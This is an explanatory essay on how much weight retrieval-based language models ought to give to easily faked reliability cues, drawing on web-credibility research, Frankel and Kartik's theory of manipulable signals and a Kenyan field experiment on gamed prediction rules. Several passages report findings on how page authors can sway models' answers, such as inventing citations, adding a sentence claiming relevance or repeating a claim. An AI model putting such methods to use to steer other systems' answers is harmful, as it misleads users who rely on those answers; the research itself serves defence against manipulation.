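# Should Language Models Trust Reliability Cues That Are Easy to Fake?

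## What the cues are and why their weight is disputed

A reliability cue is a visible feature of a text or its source that readers take as a sign of accuracy. References are the standard example, and others include a neutral tone, technical vocabulary, an author's credentials and a professional layout. These cues now matter for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because many of them search the web before answering and draw on pages that often disagree. The cues seem a sensible way to choose between pages, since careful publishers tend to display them, but careless and dishonest publishers can easily display them too.

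The dispute is about weight, which is how much a cue changes the model's answer or confidence, other things being equal. If references have zero weight, the model gives the same answer with the same confidence whether or not a page cites anything.

### How a model comes to face conflicting pages

Engineers call the underlying technique retrieval-augmented generation. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) notes that generative search engines first rewrite the user's question into search queries. The system then fetches matching pages, cuts them down to passages, and places the passages in the model's input beside the question. These pages or passages are the retrieved text, which the model can draw on when it writes its answer.

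Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) imitated this process in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* to build ConflictingQA, a dataset that pairs contested yes-or-no questions with real web pages. They turned each question into an affirmative and a negative statement, took the top Google results for both, and extracted the plain text. This removed the web address, the publication date, the page headings and everything visual. From each page they kept only the passage of a few hundred words that best matched the question.

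One of their questions is "is aspartame linked to cancer?" For the "yes" side, the search found an article from the health site Medical News Today about a large observational study, in which heavy consumers of artificial sweeteners had a 13% higher risk of cancer. The article also quotes a biology professor on the evidence from animals. For the "no" side, it found a Reuters report that the International Agency for Research on Cancer was about to list aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". Much of that passage covers objections: trade bodies for sweeteners and soft drinks attack the agency's review, an observational study in France could not prove causation, and regulators around the world authorise the sweetener. Both passages have numbers, named authorities and the neutral tone of news reporting, so counting cues would not distinguish them. Some of the authorities in the Reuters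 passage also speak for the industry.

Falsehood is only one reason why retrieved pages conflict. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) also lists ambiguous names and outdated documents, and Wan and colleagues found examples of both. Pages disagree about whether coral snakes live in Africa because "coral snake" covers Old World and New World species, and about the Florida panther because its numbers fell and later recovered. On whether artificial sweeteners are safe for diabetics, one page discusses erythritol and the other xylitol. Reliability cues can't settle cases like these. The model's answer has to reflect which snake, year or sweetener each page is about, and the dispute over cues concerns the conflicts that remain once those differences are accounted for.

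Users mostly inherit whatever weight the model gives to a cue, because they see little of how it sorts sources. *GEO-Flag* (2026) points out that a generative search engine merges competing sources into a single answer, which shows less of where each claim came from than a traditional results page that lists the sources side by side. Citations under the answer only partly help, because early audits found that many of them do not support the sentence they accompany.

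### In-text cues and source labels

The Credible Web Community Group, hosted by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, worked on this problem before chatbots were common. Its *Technological Approaches to Improving Credibility Assessment on the Web* (2018) uses "credibility signal" for any small unit of information that goes into a judgement of credibility. In *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment*, Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024) found lists of more than 200 such signals, with no agreed taxonomy. The literature they reviewed often separates signals in the content from signals in its context.

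In-text cues are features of a passage's own wording or layout, such as references, statistics, technical language and a neutral tone. A source label, such as an outlet's name, a domain or the words "verified source", indicates who published or endorses the passage.

Researchers can vary a claim's source label while holding its style fixed, or the reverse. Schuster and colleagues gave thirteen models pairs of conflicting facts in identical plain tables and changed only the label above each table, so style could play no part. Wan and colleagues removed the labels and edited the prose. Fact-checkers' software also treats the two separately. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that is part of a plugin with more than 140,000 users. One of its services checks a page's domain against lists of unreliable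 sites and known fact-checkers, while separate classifiers score the text for subjectivity, persuasion techniques and objective reporting.

A credential can be an in-text cue or a source label, depending on who supplies it. If a page's author types "reviewed by a board-certified oncologist" into the article, the credential is an in-text cue. If the search system takes a hospital's name from the page's address and attaches it to the text, the name is a source label, and the page's author had much less control over it. Professional layout mostly disappears when software reduces a page to plain text, though headings, lists and tables can survive. A model reading that text therefore sees less of the design than a human reader does. Srba and colleagues cite a study of online health information in which design accounted for 16.7% of readers' judgements, compared with 57.3% for content and 26.0%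 for the source.

A fakeable cue is a reliability cue that an unreliable source can easily display. Most in-text cues qualify. So do some source labels: the W3C group warned that many trust seals are just images that anyone can embed, and that copying the look of a known website is relatively easy. How hard a cue is to fake also changes over time. The group's companion draft, *Credibility Signals* (2018), gave journalistic language as its example of a feature that is disproportionately hard for attackers to produce. Milner and colleagues observe that generative AI can now produce plausible text in seconds, which makes that example less convincing eight years later.

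All of these cues stand in for something harder to see, such as source quality, which is how often a source's claims are true, whatever the source looks like. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) treats a source's past reliability and the independence of the evidence as cues, alongside the source's identity, the quality of the current evidence and the time of the event. Judging past reliability requires a record of the source's earlier claims, and judging independence requires comparing pages. Agreement between sources that did not copy from one another is called corroboration. It is harder to fake than a footnote, although a manipulator with many websites can imitate it.

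### The case for ignoring fakeable cues

A manipulator is someone who writes or edits pages to change what models answer. Generative engine optimisation is a related but respectable practice in which people edit web content so that AI search systems cite or repeat it. *GEO-Flag* describes it as a growing commercial practice. A company with true claims can do it as readily as one with false claims, which is partly why the fakes are hard to pick out.

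If a model gives more weight to pages with references, authors have a reason to add them. An honest author has to find and read sources, while a dishonest one can cite papers that are irrelevant or do not exist, so the cue may take less effort to fake than to earn. Once authors know that the cue is rewarded, it spreads among unreliable pages, and the pages whose authors fake it best gain the most. An accurate page that lacks the cue, such as a repair guide by a mechanic who cites nobody, loses trust relative to worse pages that have it. The W3C group called this harm to blameless publishers "friendly fire". It also expected the contest between forgers and assessors to end with competing AI systems, some of them generating language that looks perfect to the assessors, and it concluded that inspecting content was unlikely to be a viable long-term strategy by itself. The worry depends on manipulability,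 which is how strongly manipulators increase a cue when a reader gives it more weight.

Experimental evidence supports the concern that models give weight to claims that merely look rigorous. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace message thread in which four sources estimated the same quantity, and varied how one dissenting source presented its figure. Some versions included impossible statistics, such as a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. Adding valid statistics to a plausible description of methods moved the models' estimates further towards the dissenter's figure, and adding impossible ones had about 74% as much additional effect. Yet when asked to review the dubious claim on its own for statistical errors, the models usually identified the flaw in two of the three subject areas. Prompts to check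 the numbers lowered the models' trust in valid statistics as well as impossible ones.

The same experiment also counts a little against the argument. Jargon from the wrong field barely affected most of the models, so those models were not rewarding every technical-sounding sentence. Pradhan and Goley accept that giving weight to a sound method is reasonable, but object that the models did not check the reported numbers against the method.

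### The case for heeding them

Most web pages are not forgeries, and most were written without language models in mind. If careful authors cite their sources more often than careless ones, then references on those pages are evidence of reliability, and a model that ignores them loses useful information. Human readers also find it hard to do without such evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a study in which people judged claims from documents with no source names. Many said they found it hard to trust the evidence fully. Participants relied instead on format, language and, above all, the presence of statistics.

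Loi (2026) argues in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* that judging an argument purely on its merits is a substantive policy with its own drawbacks, though it sounds neutral. The policy works well when the reader can inspect a claim directly, as with a proof. Most of what AI systems read is testimony, which they cannot inspect that way, so it matters who is speaking and what they give up by saying it. Loi's example is a conservative policy institute that argues for a carbon tax. Its reasoning may match an environmental group's word for word, but the institute gives something up by making the argument.

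This argument applies more easily to source labels than to footnotes. It depends on a cue requiring some effort or sacrifice from whoever gives it, and easily faked cues by definition require little. Loi also concedes that a statement against apparent interest can be a persuasive tactic, since audiences may take an admitted weakness as a sign of honesty. His case therefore shows that ignoring sources needs a defence, but leaves open how much weight an easily faked cue deserves.

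The more practical argument is that a model that must answer will rely on something else if it gives these cues no weight. Wan and colleagues found that the models they tested largely ignored references and neutral tone and relied instead on how closely a page matched the question. Adding a single opening sentence saying that the text was about the user's question made the models substantially more likely to adopt a page's answer. Schuster and colleagues found that models preferred facts with government or newspaper labels, but the preference flipped when the same social-media table appeared twice. Repeating a claim or restating a question is even easier than inventing a bibliography, so on this view a model that ignored references would be easier to manipulate.

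Neither group of researchers claims to know which sources a model should favour. Wan and colleagues suggest that a system might summarise both sides of the aspartame question or ask the user for clarification, and they doubt that users want a model "choosing" whom to trust for them. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but note that lobbies can capture institutions and that marginalised people's accounts are sometimes more credible than the official one. Summarising both sides avoids some of the difficulty, but the system must still decide which pages count as a side.

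*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of research on how pages gain visibility in AI answers, rates the evidence that an authoritative tone helps as weak and unstable. If the tone has little effect on visibility, manipulators have little reason to fake it, so it may remain informative. If models then gave it more weight, manipulators would have more reason to fake it, and it would start to become less informative.

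### What copying does to a cue

Much of the disagreement is about how many unreliable pages copy the cue, which affects how much weight it deserves. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of 100 reliable pages and 20 of 100 unreliable pages carry references. The likelihood ratio of a cue is how much more often it appears on reliable sources than on unreliable ones, so here it is 80/20, or 4. A reader who began with even odds should give a page with references an 80% chance of being reliable. The ratio for missing references is 0.25, since 20% of reliable pages lack them against 80% of unreliable ones, and a page without them has a 20% chance of being reliable. A ratio of 1 would mean that the observation carries no information.

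Now let manipulators copy. The reliable pages stay as they were.

| Unreliable pages with references | Ratio if references are present | Ratio if references are absent | Chance page is reliable, present | Chance page is reliable, absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.25 | 80% | 20% |
| 60% | 1.33 | 0.5 | 57% | 33% |
| 80% | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.89 | 2 | 47% | 67% |

Once 60% of unreliable pages have references, references lose most of their value as evidence of reliability, but their absence still halves the odds that a page is reliable. At this point, 80 reliable and 60 unreliable pages have references, while 20 reliable and 40 unreliable pages do not. The absence of a widely copied cue can therefore be stronger evidence than its presence. A sensible model would give little credit for references at this stage and continue to mark down pages without them, although this would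 penalize the 20 reliable pages that cite nothing.

This lesson holds only for cues that most reliable pages display. Suppose instead that references appear on 20% of reliable pages and 5% of unreliable ones, which is again a ratio of 4. If copying raises the 5% to 15%, the ratio for presence falls to 1.33, as before. But the ratio for absence is now 0.94, so missing references are almost no evidence that a page is unreliable.

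At 80% copying, the presence or absence of references gives no information about reliability. Above 80%, references become a sign of unreliability, and a model that still rewards them does worse than one that ignores them.

Defenders of the cues can point out that, in the second row, the share of unreliable pages with references rises from 20% to 60% only if half of those that lacked references add them. If only one in ten did so, the share would rise to 28% and the ratio would still be about 2.9. Critics can reply that the share that matters is the one among pages the search step retrieves, not across the whole web, and that people who optimise pages for AI search work to get them retrieved.

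### Two tests for any weighting

A weighting rule must be accurate both on honest pages, whose authors were not trying to influence a model, and after manipulators respond to the rule. With the starting figures, the crude rule of believing a page if and only if it has references judges 160 of the 200 pages correctly, while a model that ignores the cue and has no other evidence can expect to judge 100 correctly. At 60% copying, the same rule judges 120 pages correctly, and at 90% copying it judges 90 correctly. The W3C group's checklist for choosing signals includes two very similar tests, whether a signal correlates strongly with accuracy and whether it will stop working once attackers see it in use.

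It is harder to establish that a cue passes the second test, because the amount of copying depends on the cue's weight. A fixed collection of pages therefore can't show how much copying a given weight would cause. A developer may do better by commitment, which means fixing a weighting rule in advance and keeping to it even when the resulting data would favour another. The theory of manipulable signals describes when commitment works better. A developer who runs only the first test will set the weight for a ratio of 4, but the released model will be used on pages where the ratio is 1.33.

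## What the theory of manipulable signals recommends

Economists studied cues that people can fake long before language models read web pages. In their usual setting, a reader adopts a rule for judging senders, the senders adjust to the rule, and the reader must then judge the adjusted signals. Banks face this problem with credit scores, colleges face it with entrance tests, and developers face it when they set how much weight a model gives to references. According to the theory, the developer should give the cue less weight than the data seem to support, but more than zero. However, some of the theory's assumptions fit web pages badly, and changing those assumptions changes the answer.

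### What a cue has to cost

A cue separates good senders from bad ones only if it is harder for the bad ones to produce. The economist Michael Spence set out this condition in a 1973 paper on job markets. Employers can't observe an applicant's ability directly, but they can observe education. If education takes able people less effort than it takes others, able people will get more of it, and employers can use it to tell the groups apart even if it teaches nothing useful.

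A cue's reliability depends on the reward for displaying it as well as the effort of producing it. Suppose that references bring a page extra readers, which its author values at 10 hours of work. If adding references takes a careful author 4 hours and a careless author 15, only careful authors will add them, and readers can trust them completely as a sign of care. If a careless author can invent them in one hour, both groups will add them. Giving a reliable cue too much weight can also make it unreliable. If readers in the first case start to value references so highly that the reward rises to 20 hours, careless authors will add them too, because the reward exceeds their 15 hours of work.

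Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, consider the case where Spence's condition holds for senders of every quality. Senders still inflate the cue, but their signals stay in order of quality, so the reader can infer each sender's quality from the signal. The reader then gains nothing by giving the cue less weight than the data support.

References on web pages probably fail Spence's condition, because faking them can take less effort than earning them. Other cues may meet it, such as a prominent invitation to report errors with a promise to publish corrections, which takes more work for an outlet that makes many errors.

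The economist Charles Goodhart gave a more pessimistic version of the problem in 1975, writing about British monetary policy. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Economists now call this Goodhart's law. On web pages, the regularity is the link between references and accuracy, and the pressure is the reader's use of that link. Goodhart's law is a good reason to expect the link to weaken, but it doesn't determine by how much, or how much weight a reader should give to references in response.

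### Quality, gaming and weight in one equation

Frankel and Kartik's model deals with cues that fail Spence's condition because senders differ in two ways at once. Some have higher quality, and some are better at inflating the cue or more willing to do it. A strong signal can come from either group. One of their own applications is a search engine that ranks websites whose owners optimise their pages. In the model, a page shows

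x = η + mβγ

where:

- x is the cue as it appears on the page, such as how well referenced the page looks.
- η (eta) is the page's quality. The model equates quality with the level the cue would have if nobody rewarded it.
- γ (gamma) is the author's gaming ability, which covers skill, resources and willingness to cheat.
- m is manipulability, a factor that applies to all authors alike.
- β (beta) is the reader's weight, meaning how much the reader's estimate of quality rises for each extra unit of the cue.

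The equation follows from the author's choice of how much to inflate the cue. The author wants the reader's estimate to be high, and each extra unit of the cue raises it by β. Inflation also causes the author a loss that rises with the square of the amount, so each further unit adds a larger loss than the last. The author stops when the next unit would add a loss greater than β, which happens at an inflation of mβγ. If the reader ignores the cue, β is zero and authors don't inflate it.

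The reader's estimate of quality is β times x, plus a constant that removes the average inflation. If all authors had the same gaming ability, the constant would remove the inflation completely and the reader could give the cue full weight. Gaming does damage in this model only because some authors game more than others, so the reader can't tell how much to subtract from any one page.

Two errors remain. The first comes from giving the cue too little weight: a reader with a weight of 0.6 picks up only 60% of the real differences in quality between pages. The second comes from gaming, and the weight enters it twice. Authors inflate the cue by mβγ, and the reader then passes a fraction β of the inflation into the estimate, which makes mβ²γ. If quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the expected squared error is

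(β − 1)² + m²β⁴

### The naive rule, the fixed point and the committed optimum

A naive developer studies pages written before anyone rewarded the cue. On those pages x equals η, so the developer naturally chooses a weight of 1. Authors then start to inflate the cue, and the estimates become inaccurate.

A more careful developer collects new pages after the release, runs the regression again and updates the weight. If the weight settles after repeated updates, it settles at the fixed point, the weight that best fits the pages people write in response to it. When quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated, the fixed point β solves m²β³ + β = 1.

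Frankel and Kartik recommend that the developer commit to a third weight, the β that minimises the error after authors have responded. This optimum solves 2m²β³ + β = 1, so it is always below the fixed point. For m = 1, they report a fixed point of about 0.68 and an optimum of about 0.59. The errors in the table and all the figures for m = 3 are illustrative calculations from their formula.

| Rule | Weight if m = 1 | Error if m = 1 | Weight if m = 3 | Error if m = 3 |
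|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the cue | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Full weight (naive) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Fixed point | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0.40 | 0.596 |
| Committed optimum | 0.59 | 0.289 | 0.33 | 0.556 |

With m = 1, full trust and no trust are equally bad. With m = 3, full trust is nine times worse, because the estimates mostly reflect who is best at gaming the cues. Both moderate weights do better than either extreme.

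The optimal weight lies below the fixed point. At the fixed point, the weight is already right for the existing pages, so a small cut makes the estimates only very slightly worse. The same cut reduces gaming, which makes the cue more informative. For small cuts this gain is larger than the harm, and the optimum is where a further cut would do as much harm as good.

Commitment is hard because the optimal weight looks too low once authors have responded to it. A developer who commits to a weight of 1/3 when m = 3 will see relatively little gaming, and a regression on the new pages will give a weight of 1/2. If the developer switches to 1/2, the error falls from 0.556 to 0.5 until authors notice, then rises to about 0.81.

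Further retraining doesn't fix this. Each regression now overshoots, and the weight swings more and more widely until it alternates between about 0.87 and 0.13, with errors of about 5.2 and 0.76. In this version of the model, repeated retraining doesn't settle when m is above 2, if authors adjust fully each time. For m = 1, the weight settles at 0.68.

The table also shows that commitment adds little in these cases, reducing the error by about 9% compared with the fixed point for m = 1 and by about 7% for m = 3. Most of the benefit comes from moving away from full trust. Frankel and Kartik show that the optimum never falls below about 79% of the fixed point when quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated, so a developer who can't commit still ends up fairly close to the optimum if the retraining settles.

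### Why the model never recommends zero

In Frankel and Kartik's model, even a cue as easy to fake as references deserves some weight, as long as its manipulability is finite. Starting from zero, a small weight β reduces the error from underusing the cue by about 2β, while the damage from gaming grows with the fourth power of β. At m = 3, a weight of 0.1 reduces the error from 1 to 0.81, and gaming accounts for less than 0.001 of that. Gaming does little damage at this weight because authors gain too little to inflate their references much, and only a tenth of any inflation reaches the reader's estimate.

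Even at m = 10, where full trust gives an error of 100, the best weight is about 0.16, with an error of about 0.77. As m rises, the best weight moves towards zero and the gain over ignoring the cue shrinks, so the case for ignoring it becomes stronger. But a developer who follows this model would always give the cue a little weight.

This result assumes that an honest cue measures quality perfectly, which no real cue does. In the previous section's example, 20% of reliable pages had no references even before anyone copied them. Suppose this imperfection is random noise with the same variance as quality. The best weight on ungamed pages is then 0.5, and with m = 1, the fixed point is 0.45 and the committed optimum is 0.42. The weight should still be above zero, because a small increase from zero does almost no harm, but a noisy cue deserves a low weight even when no one games it.

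### Where web pages may not fit

Authors may not be responding to the language model at all. Many people add references or statistics to impress human readers or search engines, and would do so whatever weight a chatbot gave them. In that case, the developer's weight has no effect on the inflation. If the inflation equals γ, the best weight is 0.5, which is what an ordinary regression on current pages gives, and a lower weight only adds error. If authors inflate by γ for other readers and also respond to the language model with m = 1, the fixed point is 0.35 and the committed optimum is 0.32. Commitment lowers the weight by less than before, but both weights are much lower.

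The first situation was probably normal when few people got answers from chatbots. Generative engine optimisation moves the web towards the second, so a regression on older pages is a poor guide to newer ones.

The worst sources may also game the most. Frankel and Kartik consider this plausible for online shops, where sellers who buy fake reviews may also sell worse products. If quality and gaming ability have a correlation of −0.5 and m is 3, the best weight falls from 1/3 to 1/4, and the error rises from 0.556 to 0.74. Full trust is especially damaging here, because pages with a stronger cue are then worse on average than pages with a weaker one. This is a continuous version of the earlier example in which 90% of unreliable pages copied the references.

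A negative correlation doesn't always call for a lower weight. When m is small, bad sources inflate their cues only enough to narrow the gap between themselves and good ones, so the reader should exaggerate the remaining difference. With m = 0.2 and a correlation of −0.5, the best weight is slightly above 1. Frankel and Kartik also describe an extreme case where the correlation is close to −1, the fixed point is hardly better than ignoring the cue, and the committed optimum is almost perfect. Commitment helps far more there than in the table, but the case requires a very particular level of manipulability.

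#### Cues with a ceiling

In the equation, authors can inflate a cue without limit, a little at a time. Most in-text cues have a maximum, such as a completely neutral tone, and a single forged page written by a language model can reach it in one step.

An appendix to Frankel and Kartik's paper covers the simplest such case, in which the cue is either present or absent. Every reliable page has it, and unreliable authors can add it to their pages at a cost of c. The reader gives one trust score to pages with the cue and another to pages without it. Unreliable authors forge the cue if the gap between the two scores is larger than c.

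Suppose half of all pages are reliable and have a true value of 1, while the rest have a true value of 0. An unreliable author forges the cue only if doing so raises the page's score by more than 0.2. A naive reader scores pages with the cue at 1 and pages without it at 0, so every unreliable author forges, and the expected squared error is 0.5. At the fixed point, every page shows the cue and gets a score of 0.5, so the cue gives no information and the error is 0.25. The committed reader scores pages with the cue at 0.6 and pages without it at 0.4. Forging would raise a page's score by only 0.2, so nobody gains by it, and the error falls to 0.16.

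The committed scores look wrong on the resulting data, because every page with the cue is reliable, yet the reader gives each one a score of only 0.6. An analyst would want to raise the score, but the forgers would come back as soon as someone did.

Two lessons here differ from those of the smoother model. First, a partial cut in weight may achieve nothing, because reducing the gap from 0.5 to 0.3 still leaves every unreliable author with a reason to forge. Frankel and Kartik attribute this to their assumption that all forgers face the same cost, and expect a more gradual benefit if costs vary. Second, the cost of forging limits how much weight is useful. If that cost falls from 0.2 to 0.02, the best scores are 0.51 and 0.49, and the error is 0.24, compared with 0.25 for ignoring the cue. Zero weight is still not optimal, but a developer who ignored the cue would lose almost nothing. For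 a cue that a language model can add to any page in seconds, this low-cost case seems more realistic than the one in the table.

#### A few expert manipulators

The formula gives an average error over all pages, which doesn't show how the error is distributed among them. A variance of 1 in gaming ability can come from many authors who game a little, or from 1% of authors with a gaming ability of 10 and 99% who never game. The formula gives nearly the same optimum in both cases, about 0.59 for m = 1, but in the second case the estimate for an average-quality page by one of the 1% is about 3.4 standard deviations too high.

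That is tolerable for a reader who scores thousands of pages and cares about the average. It's much worse for a language model that uses five pages to answer a question that an expert manipulator has targeted. A developer worried about such questions would want a lower weight than the formula gives, or a limit on how much any one page can change the answer.

#### Several readers of the same web

Commitment works only if authors respond to the reader who commits. Frankel and Kartik argue that a dominant search engine is in this position but one bank among many is not. A bank that uses credit scores less than the data support loses out to its competitors and has little effect on how borrowers behave. Frankel and Kartik therefore treat the fixed point as a prediction of where a competitive market ends up.

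Language models from several companies read much the same pages. Suppose authors respond to the average weight across a group of equally popular models, and each developer picks its best weight while taking the others' as given. With m = 1, one developer alone would choose 0.59, two would each choose 0.63, and four would each choose 0.65, close to the fixed point of 0.68. Every developer would be better off if all of them chose a lower weight, but when one developer lowers its weight, most of the benefit goes to the others. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a government could intervene to lower the weight, and note that colluding firms might also push it down. A shared standard for how models treat citations would be a milder measure of the same kind.

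#### Effort that improves the page

Frankel and Kartik treat inflating a signal as pure gaming, which leaves quality unchanged. But some authors who want to look well referenced will look things up, and some of them will find mistakes in their drafts. Giving weight to references then does some good, and Frankel and Kartik (2020), in the slides for *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, note that the best weight rises if manipulation is productive. How far this applies to references depends on whether the reader rewards real sources or just the appearance of sources, because an author who gets the same credit for an invented citation gains no extra credit by looking things up.

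According to the slides, rules more complicated than a single fixed weight can also typically do better. Frankel and Kartik prefer simple linear rules partly because a reader can commit to them more easily and others can verify the commitment. A language model's response to references may depend on the topic, the phrasing and the other pages in the input, so a developer who wants to commit to 0.59 must first be able to measure the weight and keep it at that value.

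### Several cues at once

A real reader has many cues to combine. A 2020 paper by the economist Ian Ball on scoring strategic agents extends the same framework to several features, each with its own natural level and gaming ability. Ball asks how an intermediary should combine the features into one score when a separate decision-maker will use the score as they see fit. A credit bureau, for example, can commit to a formula but can't control how banks use its scores. According to Frankel and Kartik's summary, Ball finds that, under certain conditions, a reader who controls both the formula and the decision should respond less to every feature than at the fixed point.

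Frankel and Kartik expect the reduction to be larger for features that are easier to manipulate. In their example, if the length of someone's credit history is harder to fake than how much of their credit they currently use, a credit score should rely relatively more on the history.

A cue that is easy to game can still help when combined with a harder one. In an example with two cues, one has manipulability m = 1 and the other m = 3. They measure quality equally well when nobody games them, and an author who is good at gaming one is equally good at gaming the other. The best weights are 1/2 for the harder cue and 1/6 for the easier one, in inverse proportion to their manipulability, and the error is 0.222. Dropping the easier cue increases the error by 30%, to 0.289.

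Splitting the weight between two cues helps because authors have less reason to inflate either one, and the effort of inflating a cue rises with the square of the amount. For web pages, this is a reason to give many cues modest weights instead of giving one cue a large weight. But the argument depends on each cue taking separate effort to inflate. If one instruction to a language model produces a page with references, statistics and a neutral tone, three cues are little better than one.

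### A field experiment in Kenya

Computer scientists study the same problem under the name strategic classification, usually with a yes-or-no decision such as whether to approve a loan. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2018, revised 2023) reviews this work. Early models compute the best linear rule, assuming that the reader knows how hard the rule is to game and that it is equally hard for everyone. Other models use only features that cause the outcome, so that people who respond to the rule improve themselves, though the predictions may be less accurate. Björkegren and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had estimated such a rule from data and tested it on people with a reason to game it.

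The researchers ran their experiment with the Busara Center for Behavioral Economics in Nairobi. The 1,557 participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, including calls, texts, battery level and location. The app imitated lenders in Kenya who use this kind of data to decide on small loans. Financial rules prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to how it classified them.

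In some weeks, participants received a flat payment and behaved as usual. The researchers used these weeks to learn which habits went with a high income or a good score on an intelligence test. In other weeks, the app paid each person to change one habit, with offers such as 12 Kenyan shillings for every incoming call. The researchers used the changes in behaviour to estimate how hard each habit was to fake. Outgoing texts were the easiest of the main habits to fake, with an estimated difficulty of about 0.035, compared with 0.48 for outgoing calls and 1.11 for incoming calls. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their habits as someone at the 10th.

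The researchers then built two prediction rules for each outcome. The standard rule used whatever predicted the outcome best in the flat-payment weeks. The robust rule took the estimated costs of gaming into account, much as the committed optimum does. For income, the standard rule deducted 0.395 US cents for each outgoing text and added 0.625 cents for each outgoing call. The robust rule cut the deduction for texts by 73% but the reward for calls by only 13%, in keeping with the theory. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which were nearly as easy to game, so it didn't simply avoid easily gamed habits.

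In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to participants it classified as high earners. It randomly assigned people to one of the rules and, separately, either kept the formula secret or disclosed it along with a calculator.

When participants knew the formula, the typical error in payments was $3.68 under the standard rule and 5% lower, $3.48, under the robust rule. When the formula was secret, the errors were $3.55 and $3.53. With the income and intelligence outcomes combined, the robust rule's advantage was 4% with disclosure and 0.2% without. Across all the outcomes tested, its advantage was 12% with disclosure and 1% without.

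These results support the direction of the effect the theory predicts more than its size. The disclosed income comparison used 90 person-weeks under the standard rule and 74 under the robust rule. Phone habits explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so neither rule could predict income well. If a cue were more informative about its sender, gaming could destroy more information and a better rule could preserve more.

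Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) give another reason for caution in the appendix to the paper's latest version, now titled *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. They chose which outcomes to test partly by whether the two rules differed enough, a criterion that was not in their registered plan. They acknowledge that this favours outcomes that are sensitive to gaming and may not be representative. They also left some weeks out of the main analysis because of server failures, although the robust rule kept its advantage when they put back the weeks with usable data.

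#### Dropping gameable cues, and retraining

Björkegren and colleagues also used their estimates to simulate two simpler policies. One left out the habits that were easiest to fake and trained a standard rule on the rest. This made the rule harder to game, but it also removed useful predictors, sometimes so many that accuracy got worse or nothing predictive remained. The robust rule did better in these simulations because it could still use some of the information in a gameable habit.

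The other policy was to retrain the standard rule each time people adapted. Accuracy approached that of the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. For intelligence, accuracy eventually fell below where it was before any retraining. In a separate simulation with invented data, the retrained rule alternated between high and low weights on the most gameable feature and never settled, as the equation does when m is above 2. The rule kept fitting its own training data well while failing in use, so a developer who looked only at the fit would have missed the failure.

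#### Secret weights

Keeping the formula secret seems like an easy alternative to a robust rule, and the experiment partly supports it. The standard rule did almost as well as the robust one when participants didn't know the formula. Disclosing the formula made the standard rule 17% less accurate across all outcomes, but the robust rule only 6% less accurate.

Secrecy helps only while it lasts, though. Björkegren and colleagues recount a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's decisions for several months, worked out the pattern and took $30,000 in a day. A public chatbot is easier to study than a lender, since anyone can rewrite a page, ask the same question again and compare the answers.

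Secrecy also conflicts with commitment, because authors respond to what they believe the weight is. In Frankel and Kartik's model, a low weight gives authors less reason to inflate the cue, so they have to know that it is low. A developer who quietly cuts the weight on references from 0.68 to 0.59 won't reduce gaming until authors find out, and until then the estimates will be slightly worse. Uncertainty alone can deter authors who dislike risk, but Björkegren and colleagues note that it also defeats the purpose of telling people how a system judges them.

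#### Estimating the cost of faking

To choose a weight in this way, a developer needs to know how easily authors can fake each cue. Björkegren and colleagues measured this by paying people to change one habit at a time. For web pages, a developer could reward one cue, leave the others alone and see how authors edit their pages, though this is harder when the authors haven't signed up for a study. The developer may not need to watch each author for long. The 2026 appendix repeats the estimation many times, each time using one randomly drawn paid week per person, and the average costs are almost identical to the original ones.

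Asking people to guess the costs is cheaper than measuring them. In the 2023 version, the guesses of 171 respondents, who included researchers and online workers, had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. The 2026 appendix nevertheless puts survey-based costs into the robust rule and uses the experimental estimates to predict the rule's error once it is disclosed. For income, the predicted error falls from $3.88 with the standard rule to $3.64 with the surveyed costs and $3.59 with the measured ones, so the guesses capture about four-fifths of the gain. For intelligence, the guesses make no difference, and the measured costs reduce the predicted error by only about one cent.

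## How well the cues track accuracy for classifiers and human readers

A developer needs to know both how easily authors can fake a cue and how closely the cue tracks source quality when nobody is gaming it. A noisy cue deserves a low weight, as the previous section explained, and a cue unrelated to quality would deserve none, however hard it was to fake.

To test how well cues track accuracy, some researchers build classifiers, programs that label a text as true or false, and see which features help. Others watch people judge websites. Most of the classifier work concerns news and uses fact-checkers' verdicts as the correct answers. Much of it is now dated, since the 175 papers that Srba and colleagues reviewed all appeared before May 2024.

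### Which cues go with credible articles

The survey's most direct evidence comes from only 40 news articles. Zhang and colleagues chose articles widely shared on social media, on subjects such as vaccines and climate science. Six annotators recorded 16 cues for each article, including citations of studies, quotes from outside experts, tone and the reputation of the cited works. Domain experts rated each article's overall credibility on a five-point scale. The researchers then fitted regressions that started with a full set of cues and dropped the least useful ones step by step.

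The only cues in the text that remained were clickbait titles and slippery-slope arguments. The cues that remained from the article's surroundings were fact-checkers' verdicts, the placement of adverts, and the number of requests to share the article or join a mailing list. Citations, expert quotes and tone were dropped.

References may still be useful, since a regression on 40 articles can detect only strong relationships and drops any cue that adds nothing beyond the others. But most of the cues it kept are signs of low credibility, and several of those help a publisher earn money. A site that depends on advertising can't hide them without losing income, while a manipulator who only wants to change a chatbot's answer can leave them out and lose nothing.

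Credibility ratings are also an imperfect measure of accuracy. Bhuiyan and colleagues collected more than 4,000 ratings of 50 articles on climate science, and the journalists among the raters disagreed with the scientists because the two professions applied different criteria.

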